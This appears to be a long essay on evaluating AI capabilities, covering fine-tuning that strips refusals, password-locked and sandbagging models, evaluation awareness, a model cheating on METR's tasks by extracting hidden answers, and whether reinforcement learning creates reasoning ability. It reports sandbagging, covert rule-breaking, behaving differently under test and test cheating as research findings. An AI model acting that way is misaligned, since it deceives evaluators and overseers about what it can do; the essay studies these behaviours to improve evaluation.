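*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports early evidence that fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. The researchers fine-tuned two models that would normally refuse harmful requests, Meta's Llama-2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on 10 to 100 examples of compliance. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 from each of 11 categories that the companies' policies forbid, and had GPT-4 rate how harmful each answer was. Ten examples, costing less than 20 cents in total, were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo respond to nearly any harmful instruction.

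Ten examples can't contain the information needed to answer 330 different requests, so any relevant knowledge in the models must have come from earlier training. That supports treating refusal training as a mask. But GPT-4 judged whether the answers broke the rules, and an answer can do that while giving instructions that wouldn't work. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the models stopped refusing than that they could answer competently.

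Developers can also accidentally weaken the refusals that hide a capability. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary, harmless collections of helpful answers and found that this weakened refusals too, though less than training on harmful examples did. They suggest that the models may partly forget their safety training, or that training for helpfulness works against it. A company that adapts a model for use in schools could therefore weaken its refusals without noticing.

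The obstacle is inside the model, so the case resembles Choi's glass, which has a built-in property that protects it from blows. Choi says that such a glass isn't fragile, while Clarke disagrees. As with the perfect refuser, the dispute matters most when people can retrain the model, and Qi and colleagues show that retraining can cost very little.

### Capabilities hidden on purpose

When testers recover some hidden performance from an ordinary model, they usually can't tell how much is still hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding a capability themselves. They trained *password-locked* models, which perform well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise answer like a much weaker model. The researchers could measure full performance with the password, then try to recover it without the password and see how close they came.

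On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a whole program. Training on some problems also improved performance on others, including some locked with a different password.

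It is more natural to say that such a model's ability to write code is masked than to say, in Choi's way, that the model is able to write code when given the password and unable to when simply asked. The demonstrations restored good code without the password, so writing code can't require it.

When the demonstrations came from a weak model, though, fine-tuning left the locked model short of its full performance, no matter how many the researchers used. This could be a serious limit for models that are better than people at some task, since nobody could write good demonstrations for them. If testers can at least recognise good answers, reinforcement learning often recovers most of the performance, but it can fail if the model never produces a good attempt to reward.

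*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that a small edit to a model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes while it processes a prompt, can recover hidden capabilities as well as fine-tuning does. An earlier comparison by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) had concluded that editing activations fails. Because the edit leaves the model's weights unchanged, the recovered performance is harder to dismiss as something the model has just learned. But the edit recovered nothing from models with a defence called circuit-breaking, which diverts the model's internal processing afresh every time the network runs. Testers who relied on this method alone would have concluded that those models had no hidden capabilities.

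An outside evaluator must first find out whether a model is hiding something, which the researchers in these experiments already knew. Deliberate underperformance on a test is called *sandbagging*. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a contest to see whether evaluators can detect it. The UK AI Security Institute ran the study with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic.

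A red team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, which the red team could prove with a password that raised their scores by at least 10 percentage points. The other three were honest, though two had odd habits such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which were which. They first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' activations. They then had another 80 person-hours when they could also fine-tune the models. A classification counted as correct if the blue team gave a sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging, or an honest model at most 50%.

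| Model | Sandbagging? | Blue team's estimate before fine-tuning | Estimate after fine-tuning was allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. At the end of the first phase, the only model they were confident in recommending for release was Cedar. (The scoring rules rewarded extreme estimates, so the team probably exaggerated its confidence.)

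Yew shows how expectations can mislead an evaluator. It was a copy of a small model that the blue team already had and knew to be honest. The red team had added layers that did nothing, which made it look much larger. The blue team expected more from a model of that size and mistook its ordinary failures for sandbagging.

Trying different prompts, the usual way to remove a mask, misled the team. Honest models also improved under some prompts, even irrelevant ones such as Bible verses, and each model responded to different prompts. Cedar improved less than some of the honest models did. *Probes*, simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's activations, did flag Cedar, but the team didn't trust them because double negatives also triggered them.

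Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the task was much more effective and restored full performance in both sandbaggers. The blue team ran out of time to try it on Oak, so Taylor and colleagues confirmed that result after the game. But fine-tuning also raised Baobab's score on hard science questions by 10 points, even though Baobab was hiding nothing. Oak gained about 35 points on the task where it sandbagged, while entering its password restored only 13. An evaluator who counted the whole gain as hidden ability would have overestimated what Oak was hiding by more than 20 points.

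The difference between restoring performance and detecting concealment may not matter much to someone deciding whether a model is dangerous. They can fine-tune every model and use the higher score, whatever caused the gain. The difference matters more if they want to know whether to trust the developer.

The study included only one blue team and ten models, five of them in an easier trial game, where the evaluators did better. The red team also trained the models directly to conceal their abilities, so they may differ from a model that came to sandbag in some other way. Basani, Tan and Li warn in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that fine-tuning may erase deception that researchers have trained into a model, which would make the method look better than it is. Taylor and colleagues expect that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag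 for reasons of their own.

### Failing more often than chance

Some failures show that the person knows the answer. Clinicians who suspect a patient of faking memory loss can give them a multiple-choice test. A patient who really can't remember will score about as well as someone guessing. A patient who scores far below that must be recognising the right answers in order to avoid them. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser would average 25 right answers and would score 14 or lower in fewer than one test in a hundred.

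*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested small language models that researchers had told to underperform. The models tended to favour particular positions in the list of options rather than avoid the right answers. If a model always picks the second of four options and the right answers are evenly spread across positions, it will get about 25% right, just as if it were guessing.

A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), examined the positions of the chosen answers. A tester can shuffle the options to see whether a model's choices follow the content or the position. A strong preference for one position is a warning sign, but a weaker one than a score below chance, because a model that knows nothing might have the same preference. According to the paper, a sufficiently sophisticated model could also imitate both the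 accuracy and the answer pattern of a weaker one. So a score at chance doesn't rule out hidden knowledge, though a score well below chance is strong evidence of it.

### When the model recognises a test

If a machine makes a live wire dead whenever a conductor comes near, touching the wire with a conductor won't reveal that it was live. A test could similarly miss a language model's capability if the model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test. Researchers call the capacity to tell tests from real use *evaluation awareness*.

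In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published work on training models not to take *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule. The anti-scheming training cut the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of cases in which a model's written reasoning mentioned being in an evaluation, from 2.3% to 4.5% in o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% in the smaller o4-mini. OpenAI accepts that this greater awareness may have confounded the results.

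The cases where o3 mentioned a test could explain at most about 4.5 points of the 12.6-point drop in covert action, if the two rates apply to the same cases. This assumes o3 would have acted covertly in all of the 4.5% of cases where it mentioned a test, and held back only because of the test. The other 8 points must have another explanation. The training may have worked, or the model may have recognised tests without mentioning them.

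The larger increase came from an experimental OpenAI training run meant only to improve capabilities. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that mentions of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% during that run. So awareness can grow without anyone training for it. The researchers also inserted or deleted remarks such as "This might be an alignment test" in the models' reasoning, and found that this changed how often the models acted covertly. This is better evidence than the percentages because it shows that such remarks affect behaviour rather than just accompany it.

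OpenAI has since found similar growth during capabilities training in o3 and newer models. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such awareness in 20% of cases at first and 80% by the end of training. The figures for different models aren't directly comparable, because each company used its own tests, but they all went up.

A model may recognise more than it writes down, so Li and colleagues asked 12 models directly whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test. Of these, 413 did and 333 came from real use. As with Zhou and colleagues' predictions, the score is how often a model ranks a random pair correctly, here one transcript from a test and one from real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model in each company's family did best.

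The wording of the questions mattered here too. Questions that worked well on one model could be nearly useless on another, and using the same set for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08. An unsuitable prompt can therefore hide even a model's ability to recognise tests. The study also measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not how often they consider whether they are being tested while working on something else. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) adds that this depends on how the prompt frames the situation.

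Evaluation awareness may not be a fink. A fink adds or removes the causal basis of a disposition, but a language model's weights don't change while it answers a question. If the weights are the causal basis, a model that recognises a test still has all the powers it had before.

The analogy works better if the bearer of the disposition is a single conversation rather than the model. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps and then works from what it has written. Once it has written "This might be an alignment test", the conversation may have lost a disposition to covert action that it had a moment earlier, which is fairly close to the case of the wire that goes dead. But developers usually want to know how the model behaves across many conversations.

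Voudouris and colleagues describe this more simply, treating signs of oversight as one more condition for a tester to vary. If a model behaves well when it detects oversight and badly otherwise, a test in which it detects oversight correctly measures one part of its response function. The tester would be wrong to assume that the rest of the function looks the same.

This description seems right for propensities, such as a tendency to act covertly, but "mask" is better for capabilities. A model that writes poor code because it has recognised a test can still write good code, and would do so if the signs of a test were missing.

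The choice between these descriptions affects what a tester should do. If recognition of the test masks a capability, the tester can remove the mask by any means that doesn't supply the capability, possibly including fine-tuning. But fine-tuning is a bad way to measure a propensity, because it may change the propensity itself. The tester should instead vary how test-like the situation appears and record the behaviour each time. Even the best model in Li and colleagues' study sometimes mistook tests for real use, so some tests are likely to pass as real. How a model behaves in those is probably the best available guide to what it does when nobody is testing it.

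A model that detects a test may behave well because of it, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. This uncertainty also makes it tempting to explain away unwelcome results. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) looked for signs that models in the o3 line increasingly aim at whatever earns a high grade. Reasoning about the test itself became more common over training, but the readable signs of reward-seeking stayed roughly flat. According to the paper, reward-seeking most likely did increase, and reasoning about the test corrupted the measurement. That may be true, and other work has found such increases. But the measurement can't refute the hypothesis if a rise is taken as confirmation and a flat result as concealment.

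### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In 2019 Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen studied models that classify whether one sentence follows from another. The models did well on the standard test, but they could have done so by answering yes whenever the second sentence reused words from the first. So the researchers wrote pairs for which that rule fails. For example, "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" doesn't imply "The judge thanked the lawyer", though it contains every word of the second sentence. The models usually gave the wrong answer on pairs like this.

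The rule of thumb mimicked understanding on the standard test, much as the Hater of Styrofoam mimics fragility. More questions of the same kind wouldn't have revealed this, because the rule would have worked on most of those too. The researchers needed questions on which understanding and the rule lead to different answers.

Memorised answers are another kind of mimic. Models can memorise answers when test questions get into the training data, a problem called *contamination*. Researchers can check for it by writing new questions. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The strongest models did about equally well on both. Even the models that did worse still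 solved many of the new problems, so their scores on the old ones exaggerated a real capability and were not purely a mimic.

In a purer example from the auditing games, the task was to win or draw at noughts and crosses against a perfect player. After fine-tuning on a single recorded game, most of the models scored nearly 100%. The opponent always answered the same moves in the same way, so a model could succeed by repeating the recorded moves. Testing against an opponent that varied its replies would have shown whether the models could play.

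Shortcuts can also distort measurements of evaluation awareness. Li and colleagues found that all the models they tested, Claude or not, tended to take conversations written by Claude models for real use. Which model had written a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in their ratings of real conversations. If most of the real conversations in a study come from Claude and the tests don't, a model can seem good at recognising tests when it is partly reacting to writing style. They recommend using real conversations written by models from the same family as the model under test.

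### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out about hidden tests.

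The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves 5 honestly, cheats on 9 and fails 6. Its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 45% (5 out of 11) if the tester leaves out the cheating runs. Only the 70% figure is above 50%, so whether tasks of this length are within the model's 50% horizon depends on the scoring rule.

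Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the usual rule puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success makes the time horizon about 24 times as long. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model's capabilities aren't far beyond its competitors'.

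The choice between the figures depends on what counts as the manifestation. If it is a working program written within the rules, a stolen answer is a mimic, and counting it as success is wrong. If it is a passing mark from the scoring software by any means, the model succeeded. The first definition is the natural one for a test of software engineering, because people want software that works. But the runs that METR counts as failures deserve close attention from anyone worried about hacking, because finding and exploiting a bug in the test environment is a real display of a different capability.

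Counting cheating as failure can underestimate what a model can do. When a model steals the answer, the run doesn't show whether it could have done the work. The cheating may have imitated a capability the model lacks, but if the model could have done the work, the shortcut masked a capability it has, and the 11.3-hour figure is too low.

Harding and Sharadin would probably discard these runs, since the outputs aren't directed at the task. That seems the fairest rule in principle, but here it leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends from 13 hours to more than a year. A better remedy is to close the loopholes and run those tasks again. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so stating more clearly what the task forbids might recover some of the missing data.

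METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model cheated openly, because this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more dangerous behaviour. METR might worry more about a later model that cheated much less, because it could have learned to avoid detection.

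## Revealing a capability or creating one

In the auditing games, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in both sandbagging models, which suggests that they already had the capability. But with enough examples, the same kind of training can teach a network to translate Welsh when it could previously produce only gibberish. So success after an intervention is evidence of an earlier capability only if the intervention didn't create that capability.

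In *On the Soul*, Aristotle notes a similar ambiguity in what people say about knowledge. A child who has never studied grammar is a potential knower because human beings can learn it, though she would have to change by learning. A sleeping grammarian is also a potential knower, but she already has the knowledge and only needs the opportunity to use it.

In her 2015 book *Potentiality*, Vetter calls a potentiality to acquire a further potentiality an *iterated potentiality*. The child who can't parse a sentence but can learn to has one. There can be more than two steps, since a baby has to learn to talk before it can study grammar.

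Iterated potentialities are very common. Any network of a suitable size, even one with random weights, has one for translating Welsh, because training could give it the capability. We therefore learn little from the fact that a model *could come to* translate Welsh unless we also know what it would take.

In simple cases, prompting reveals a capability the model already has, and training creates a new one. But fine-tuning that removes a refusal teaches the model almost nothing, even though it changes the weights. A prompt that includes a Welsh grammar and dictionary may teach the model a lot without changing the weights.

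### From rewording to retraining

Testers have many ways to bring out a capability. In rough order from light to heavy, they are:

| Intervention | What it changes | How it might supply the success itself |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the request | The prompt | The new wording gives away the answer |
| Worked examples | The prompt | The examples teach the method |
| Step-by-step reasoning | The text the model works from | The tester dictates the steps |
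| Repeated sampling | The number of attempts | One of many guesses is right |
| Tools | The surroundings | The tool does the task |
| Light fine-tuning | The weights, usually slightly | The training examples contain the answers |
| Long training | The weights, possibly a great deal | Training teaches the capability from scratch |

Harding and Sharadin think that worked examples help partly by getting the model to try the right task, while step-by-step reasoning raises its chance of success when it tries.

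Suppose a model receives 100 sums, attempts 40 and gets 20 right. With worked examples in the prompt, it attempts 80 and gets 40 right. When asked to reason step by step instead, it still attempts 40 but gets 36 right. Both changes raise the score, but the examples leave the success rate per attempt at 50%, while step-by-step reasoning raises it to 90%.

Worked examples may only change how often a model tries, which reveals a capability it already had, but they can also teach it a new one. Suppose a tester invents an operation, ★, that doubles the first number and adds the second, so 3 ★ 4 is 10 and 5 ★ 1 is 11. No model could know this rule beforehand. If a model works out new cases after seeing a few examples, it already had the capability to infer simple rules, and it acquired the capability to compute ★ during the conversation, without any change to its weights. Its earlier potential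 to acquire that capability is an iterated potentiality.

Step-by-step reasoning is easier to classify. The model writes the intermediate results itself, as the reader of Chomsky's sentence does with the pencil, so nobody has given it the answer. Its success reveals a capability to solve the problem with written working, though it may still be unable to answer immediately.

Harding and Sharadin suggest that if a model learns to do something through fine-tuning with very little computation compared with its original training, that is indirect evidence that it already had the ability. They also propose that the amount of computation might measure how difficult the capability is to elicit. This measure doesn't set a boundary between revealing a capability and creating one, and they see no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and training a new one that starts from the old one's weights.

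### One success in 256 attempts

Repeated sampling changes neither the prompt nor the weights, but it can make a model look far more capable. Suppose each attempt at a problem has probability p of being right, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 0.01 and k is 256, then 0.99 to the power 256 is about 0.08, and pass@256 is about 92%. A model that fails a problem 99% of the time will therefore probably solve it at least once in 256 attempts.

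| Chance of success per attempt | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 92% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 10% |

Testers don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from a larger set of n answers, of which c are right. The usual estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If one of four answers is right, three of the six possible pairs include it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%.

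One correct answer shows that success is possible, but it is possible even for Harding and Sharadin's model that picks tokens at random. One success in 256 attempts suggests a success rate of about 0.4%, which is too low for most purposes.

When a model produces many answers, it matters whether anyone can recognise the right one. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests can run 256 programs and keep one that passes, so the model and the tests together may solve her problem quite reliably. Someone who receives 256 different medical diagnoses is no better off if one of them is correct but they can't tell which.

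A checker can also let a system succeed by guessing. Anyone can open a bicycle lock with a three-digit code by trying all 1,000 codes, because the lock opens at the right one. The AIME, an American mathematics competition that AI researchers often use as a benchmark, has a similar weakness because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A random guess has a 0.1% chance of being right, so 1,024 guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer to a given problem.

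Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Invisible Leash* that a checker's rare false acceptances can also affect results when the number of samples is large. If a checker wrongly accepts one bad answer in 10,000, a model that never solves a problem still has a 56% chance of appearing to solve it at least once in 8,192 attempts.

### Does reinforcement learning add anything?

The most detailed argument over whether training reveals capabilities or creates them concerns *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. In this method, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program marks them right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. Models trained this way do much better at mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether these models have learned to solve new problems or only to solve more reliably the problems they could already solve sometimes.

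Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. They mostly used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and also Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original *base models* caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

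| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's success rate on a single attempt, but the share of problems it could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell by 5 percentage points. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once. A trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

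Random guessing could explain some of the base model's correct answers after many attempts, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. Of 25 hard school-level problems, 24 had at least one answer with correct reasoning. For the AIME, they first removed problems the model could sometimes guess correctly without reasoning. The base model solved seven very hard problems from the rest, and five of the six they could judge clearly had a correct line of reasoning. The same pattern appeared in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is close to impossible.

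Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already available in the base models. As further evidence, they report that a base model assigned quite high probability to the trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two problems. *Distillation*, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, instead raised the success rate at every number of attempts, and they think it can add new ways of reasoning.

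Their results support a narrower conclusion than "reinforcement learning creates no capabilities". By the reliability standard, a model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts isn't able to solve it. If training raises that to 80 in a hundred, it has created the ability by this standard, even though the correct answer was always possible. The change is like making a merely breakable object fragile.

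Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia were more optimistic in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual, on a wider range of tasks, and argued that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve, especially where the base model is weak. Several of them then worked with Wu and colleagues on a more demanding comparison, with up to 16,384 attempts per question on some tasks.

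Whether the trained model kept its lead over the base model with more attempts depended on the task. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the trained model got 96% of questions right with one attempt and the base model got 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model scored 30% and the base model 40%. On three other puzzle types, an early version of the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts shown. Across all the benchmarks, the second version of the trained model solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, and failed 175 that the base model did solve.

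Some of those gains and losses may be due to chance. If a model has a 1 in 8,192 chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, it will succeed at least once in about 63% of runs with 8,192 attempts. The question could therefore move from "solved" to "unsolved" without any change in the model. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that rare successes vary between runs, but losses outnumbered gains in every model they tested.

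### Learning from failures

A simple calculation helps explain why ordinary reinforcement learning adds so little. A common method compares each answer with the others to the same problem and gives it a score, the *advantage*:

A = (r − r̄) / (σ + ε)

Here r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of r across the group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one answer out of 16 is right, r̄ is 0.0625 and σ is about 0.24. The right answer gets an advantage of about 3.9 and each wrong one about −0.26, so training strongly favours the right one. If all 16 are wrong, r and r̄ are both 0, so every advantage is 0 and the rewards have no effect on the weights.

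If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 16 attempts will all fail 85% of the time, but 512 attempts will all fail only 0.6% of the time. This fits the results of *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which continued training the *ProRL* model. That model had stopped improving after about 3,000 steps with 16 answers per problem, and it started improving again with 512. *BroRL* attributes this to small samples missing many correct continuations, which training may then make less likely by accident.

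More sampling doesn't help if the model never finds a solution. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore supplied some solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, trained the model briefly on the teacher's solutions, and then returned to reinforcement learning. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5.

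Even without a teacher, though, training sometimes enables a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during training, although losses elsewhere increasingly offset these gains. Training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed also raised pass@256 on difficult benchmarks. This is hard to reconcile with the calculation above, so a model must be able to learn something from such failures under at least some training rules.

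The outcome also depends on the model and the task. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that a base model with 7 billion parameters eventually caught up with its trained version on the AIME, but one with 32 billion never did. On logic puzzles, which probably appear less often in the original training data, training extended the range of problems that models of both sizes could solve.

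*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two sides by proposing that early training narrows a model's range and prolonged training widens it. Wu and colleagues saw nearly the opposite in one 300-step run. On two benchmarks, the model's range widened slightly before ending up narrower than at the start. Their run may have been too short to reach the widening stage, but then the proposal needs to specify how long a tester should train a model before expecting its range to widen.

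These experiments suggest that reinforcement learning mostly makes occasional successes reliable, but also adds some new successes and loses others. The models tested were fairly small, and the results differed between the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models, so the same balance may not hold in the largest ones.

### Present inside before a prompt can reach it

Researchers can sometimes look for a capability inside a network. Core Francisco Park and colleagues did this in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) with a small image generator trained on simple shapes. They left some combinations of properties, such as a particular size with a particular colour, out of the training data and tracked when the model learned to produce them.

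At a certain point in training, the researchers could get the model to draw a missing combination by adjusting its internal signals for the separate properties. Ordinary prompts for the same combination didn't work until later in training. Anyone who tested the model with prompts alone would have concluded that it gained the capability later than it did.

Like Aristotle's sleeping grammarian, the model already had the ability, but the usual method didn't yet bring it out. The adjustment pushed the model towards something like "more blue" and didn't contain a picture of a small blue circle, so the model must have done most of the combining of size and colour itself. But an internal edit, like a prompt, could supply too much of the solution. If researchers copied in the internal state of another model that had already solved the task, a success might show only that the receiving model could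 pass on the result.

Experiments with simple shapes are very different from experiments with language models, but the activation edits in the sandbagging experiments support the same general point.

### Where to draw the line

The amount of training needed to bring out a capability is an unreliable test of whether it was already present. In their locked models, Greenblatt and colleagues had hidden the skills of programming and answering multiple-choice questions in the same way, but they needed far more demonstrations to unlock the multiple-choice skill.

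A small amount of training can also produce a success that reveals very little, as it did for the models that copied one recorded game of noughts and crosses. A lot of training may only make existing successes more frequent, as the 450 steps mostly did for Qwen2.5-7B.

Another proposal is to judge by how much information the intervention supplies, which is also the idea behind banning dictionaries from translation tests. It fits the contrast between reinforcement learning and distillation, since a mark of "right" or "wrong" gives a model much less information than a full solution does. When Wu and colleagues trained copies of one base model on the same problems, the copy that learned from written solutions solved 67% of one benchmark's questions within 256 attempts. The copy that learned from rewards solved 55%, though it did better with a single attempt.

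A learner that can experiment can acquire a capability from very little instruction. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, started with random play and learned Go from the results of games against itself, without being given any expert moves. It couldn't play well beforehand, so the absence of outside instruction doesn't show that a capability was there from the start. A short hint may also supply the one idea a model lacks, and it can be hard to say how much of the solution that idea provides.

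A further test is whether the model succeeds on tasks unlike those in the intervention. This would catch the noughts-and-crosses players, but it can't always distinguish revealing a capability from creating one, because good teaching also generalises. A child who learns to carry digits from a few examples can then add numbers she has never seen, though she couldn't before the lesson.

Experiments on combining skills show how hard such cases can be. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers. The models then handled larger sets of numbers and forms of solution that were absent from their training. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on problems with two linked parts raised a small model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69%. *OMEGA* (2025), by contrast, found that models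 that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem required both.

*Select and Improve* (2026) comes closest to isolating the difference. Its models could already solve each part of a chain of problems. Reinforcement learning taught them to solve chains of three to five parts if they had also seen examples of two-part chains, but brought no improvement if they hadn't. An earlier study had found that models could learn to combine skills without such help, so the result may depend on the setting.

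These models had the separate skills and could learn to combine them, which is an iterated potentiality to solve the long chains. Saying they could solve the chains all along would be misleading, since they failed even after reinforcement learning unless they had seen short, two-part examples. But those examples didn't contain the longer solutions. A tester who reports only that the models "had the capability" or "lacked it" leaves out that they needed the two-part examples.

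## How to state and support a claim about what a system can do

The sentence "the model can write malware" may be true of a set of weights and almost false of the chatbot that runs on them. Suppose the bare model complies with 40% of requests for a certain kind of malicious code, and a filter blocks 95% of the answers that contain it. The chatbot then delivers the code in response to 2% of requests. A programmer who tries ten different wordings, each with an independent 2% chance of success, gets the code about 18% of the time. The 40% figure describes the model, the 2% figure describes the deployed system, and the 18% figure describes the system together with its user, so the three don't conflict.

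### Choosing the bearer

Voudouris and colleagues list the main things an evaluator could mean by "the system": the weights alone; the model with its filters, sampling settings and *system prompt* (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's first message); the model in conversation with a user; or the whole product, with its search and fact-checking tools. They think every evaluation should cover the system people use, and that safety evaluations may also need to look more closely at the bare model. Their example of a glass in a protective box helps to explain why. A strong enough shake will still break the glass, and someone who knows what breaks a bare glass can better predict when the box will fail to protect it.

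Harding and Sharadin suggest a rule, the *fixed-point perspective*, for deciding what counts as part of a model. If something stays the same in every evaluation of the model, it makes sense to count it as part of the model, while anything that testers vary is a background condition. Testers routinely try different prompts with the same weights, so the weights are part of the model and the prompts are background conditions. If a developer links many calls to a model in an elaborate arrangement, Harding and Sharadin would treat the result as a new model.

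The rule fits current practice, but it makes the boundary depend on what testers try. If every evaluator reached a model through the company's website, the content filter would never vary and so would count as part of the model. But someone who stole the weights would have the model without the filter. For safety purposes, the rule should cover everything that a person with access could change, including what no evaluator has changed yet.

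Harding and Sharadin think a perfect content filter masks the model's general ability, much as bubble wrap protects the vase in Mandelkern and colleagues' example. Real filters let some harmful answers through, so a claim about the filtered system also needs to state how often this happens.

A claim about what people can do with a model is different from a claim about what the model can do alone, and it is harder to test. For example, inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that couldn't create it alone. Voudouris and colleagues argue that when a group of people tries to hack a computer system with a model's help, the outcome depends even more on the people than on the model. Sorting the participants by skill isn't enough, because team size, motivation and knowledge of *jailbreaks* (prompts that get round a model's refusals) also matter. A report on such a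 test should therefore describe the participants as carefully as the software.

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks and argue that the bearer of intelligence nearly always includes some of the surroundings. They begin with the example of a battery, a wire and a socket that together light any bulb somebody screws in. No single part or pair of parts can do this, so the disposition belongs to all three together.

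Barack and Jaegle then apply the same reasoning to people. Otto has Alzheimer's disease but eventually reaches a museum in Manhattan, because the regular grid of streets limits how lost he can get. Notto has the same illness and gets there faster with a notebook. Wotto, who is also ill, has lost his phone in the woods and can only wander. On their view, a system that has a disposition would respond to the stimulus with its actual makeup. If it wouldn't, either it lacks the disposition or we have picked out the wrong system. Since people can't perform most tasks without suitable surroundings, the right system is the person in a context.

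Barack and Jaegle raise a serious objection to their own view. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but nobody thinks the carbon dioxide is part of the plant. They reply that we should count as part of the bearer only what is specific to the task, such as Otto's notebook, and leave out what a great many kinds of task require, such as the oxygen he breathes. They admit that this rule won't settle every case. For a language model, it would count a database connection as part of the bearer, but not the electricity supply.

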